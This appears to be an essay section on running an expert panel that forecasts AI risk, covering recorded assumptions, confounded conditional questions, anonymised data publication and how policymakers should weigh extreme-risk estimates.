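### Why forecasts of risk need stated assumptions

A forecast of harm depends on what people do to prevent it. Leila thinks that an AI-caused disaster has a 20% chance of happening within five years if governments don't require safety tests, and a 5% chance if they do. She gives such a requirement a 60% chance, so her overall forecast is:

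0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 20% = 3% + 8% = 11%

If governments read Leila's warning, require the tests and prevent the disaster, critics may say that she exaggerated, even though her forecast for a world with testing was only 5%. Her overall forecast can also fall without any change in her view of the technology. If she becomes 80% sure that governments will require the tests, it drops to 8%. A minister might take the drop as evidence that the tests are no longer necessary, although her forecast fell only because she became more confident that governments would require them.

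The ECB's experience is a good argument for recording such assumptions. The bank collects them, so Allayioti and colleagues could trace about 80% of the variation in one-year inflation forecast errors since April 2010 to errors in the assumptions. Oil prices mattered most, and labor costs explained none of the variation. Without this record, the bank could still have measured the forecast errors, but it would have struggled to tell whether forecasters had misunderstood inflation or just failed to predict oil prices.

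The 80% figure depends partly on one unusual period, because interest-rate assumptions explained little before the high inflation that began around 2022. A war can also raise oil prices and disrupt supplies at the same time, in which case the analysis attributes some of the damage from the disruption to the oil price. The figure isn't an estimate for AI, and nobody can calculate one later unless the panel records its members' assumptions now.

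Each core wave could ask panelists for four forecasts: how much computing power the largest training run will use in two years, whether current limits on chip exports will continue, whether any major government will require safety tests before release, and how fast AI will progress. Panelists should also give a probability for any policy they expect. Answering would take a few minutes, and the questions should stay the same for years, like the rest of the core.

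### Conditional questions and their difficulties

A conditional question gives every respondent the same assumption. Karger and colleagues asked for overall economic forecasts, then for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for the probability of each scenario. Economists expected growth of 3.5% a year under rapid progress. Respondents also estimated how six policies would affect growth and employment, and separately said whether they supported each one. This separation is worth copying because experts can agree that a law would reduce risk but disagree about whether it would be worth the cost.

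Conditional forecasts can take a long time to score. LEAP's median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. The scenarios describe progress by 2030, so the organizers will know the losses before they know which forecast applies. They can then score only that forecast, and people may disagree about which scenario happened.

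A conditional forecast also doesn't show what a policy would cause. In Alexander's example, forecasters are asked whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. They might say yes only because a bad economy helps the opposition win. The same problem can make a good safety law look dangerous. In the following example, a law halves the risk of disaster whether AI turns out to be dangerous or manageable, but governments are far more likely to pass it if AI is dangerous.

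| | AI is dangerous | AI is manageable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that governments pass the law | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of disaster without the law | 40% | 2% |
| Risk of disaster with the law | 20% | 1% |

The chance that the law passes is 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 10%, or 31%. If it passes, AI is probably dangerous, and the risk of disaster is (0.24 × 20% + 0.07 × 1%) / 0.31, or about 16%. If it doesn't pass, AI is probably manageable, and the risk is (0.06 × 40% + 0.63 × 2%) / 0.69, or about 5%. An honest forecaster would say that disaster is about three times as likely if the law passes as if it doesn't. A reader could wrongly conclude that the law triples the risk, although it halves the risk whether AI is dangerous or manageable.

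The organizers can avoid this by asking panelists to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the law passes. The result of a coin toss isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is, so the answers become 6.7% with the law and 13.4% without it. Nobody can score these answers, because governments don't decide laws by coin toss, but they address the question a legislator has. The report should label them as estimates of a policy's effect and keep them separate from ordinary conditional forecasts.

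Another approach is to add the hidden causes as further conditions. But ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panelist. Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could handle them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and nobody has shown how well they estimate causes. The institute is now testing this with a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see the result. That should give useful early evidence, though a game has much simpler rules than politics.

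### What to publish

Each report should begin with one page for officials that gives the median, the spread, the change among continuing members and the main assumptions. It should link to a data file with everything that a researcher needs to check that page:

- every panelist's answers to the core questions, under a code number and without a name
- full probability distributions, including the small probabilities that charts tend to hide
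- the matched-sample series and the number of people behind each change
- the exact wording and screen for every wave
- a dated list of corrections, with the old and new figures

Staff can automate most of the reporting. *Americans' Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a survey whose software sends questions to a small random sample, removes identifying details from the answers, publishes the data file and updates a public dashboard. Automatic publication makes it harder for organizers to delay an awkward result. An expert panel should also have a person check the data before release, because its members are much easier to identify than randomly chosen members of the public.

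Every table and chart needs a version number so that, after a correction, someone who finds an old copy in 2035 can see at once that a newer one exists. Copies of LEAP's original paper still describe the 23% figure for rapid progress as a probability, even though the institute has corrected its own version.

Publishing individual answers can also make panelists less candid. An employee of an AI company may give a lower risk estimate if colleagues could work out who gave it. Removing names and employers isn't enough, because a code number still links all of a person's answers, and some of those answers may already be public. For example, the superforecaster Dan Mayland has made his three Millennium Prize forecasts public. If only one row in a data file contained those numbers, anyone could identify it as his and read his other answers. In the same way, a panelist who mentions one forecast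 in an interview could accidentally reveal what they think about their employer's products.

A sensible compromise is to publish linked answers only for the core questions, with broad labels such as "industry", and to warn panelists about discussing their exact forecasts. Answers to topical questions could appear under new code numbers each time. Researchers who need the full record could apply to use it on a secure computer at the university or central bank that holds the archive. This would slow some research, but losing the frank answers of company employees would damage a panel on AI risk more.

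Written explanations need more protection than numbers because a panelist's style, job history or favorite example can reveal who wrote them, and AI systems can search for such clues quickly. Murphy and colleagues are looking for ways to display some of LEAP's explanations without compromising privacy. The organizers should publish summaries by default and ask permission before quoting anyone at length.

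### How much weight policymakers should give the results

There is a serious case for giving expert surveys little weight in policy on extreme risks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI-caused extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. (Narayanan later coauthored LEAP's paper.) Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. Nobody has comparable data or theory for an AI catastrophe, so experts have to estimate its probability by judgment.

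Small differences between such judgments can also change a policy decision. LEAP's median expert gives a 0.3% chance by 2030 of a catastrophe that would kill more than 800 million people. A measure that cut this risk by a tenth would save at least 240,000 lives on average. If the true risk is 0.001%, the same measure would save about 800. An official could justify almost any cost using the first estimate but might reject the measure using the second. No survey can establish which estimate is closer to the true risk.

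Forecasters have done badly even on questions about AI that resolved quickly. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it solved one in September. Surveys can also give experts too much influence over choices that depend on values. For example, knowing more about the economy doesn't entitle economists to decide how much security workers should have. Karger and colleagues found that 72% of the economists they surveyed supported retraining workers affected by AI and only 14% supported a job guarantee, while the public favored both.

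Policymakers will rely on someone's judgment whether or not a panel exists. Without one, they will probably hear most from company leaders and campaigners, who choose when to speak and rarely give precise forecasts. Murphy and colleagues show that most LEAP forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. An official who reasonably doubts the panel's numbers can still learn from them that those leaders don't represent the field. Wide disagreement among panelists is also useful, because it gives officials reason to avoid any policy that makes sense only if one estimate is right.

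Officials can use the surveys, but they should not put the medians into a cost-benefit calculation as if they were accident statistics. They should test a proposed measure against the whole range of expert estimates. Mandatory incident reporting, for example, may be worth its modest cost even if the risk of catastrophe is 0.01%, whereas a long ban on training large models would need much stronger evidence. Officials can give more weight to the panel's forecasts of adoption or cybercrime once it has a track record on those subjects.

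For extreme risks, changes in the panel's estimates over time may be more useful than the estimates themselves. A regulator could commit to holding a public review whenever the median estimate among continuing panelists doubles within a year. The review would examine whether new evidence, changed assumptions or a flaw in the survey caused the increase, and the regulator would have to base any new rule on the findings.
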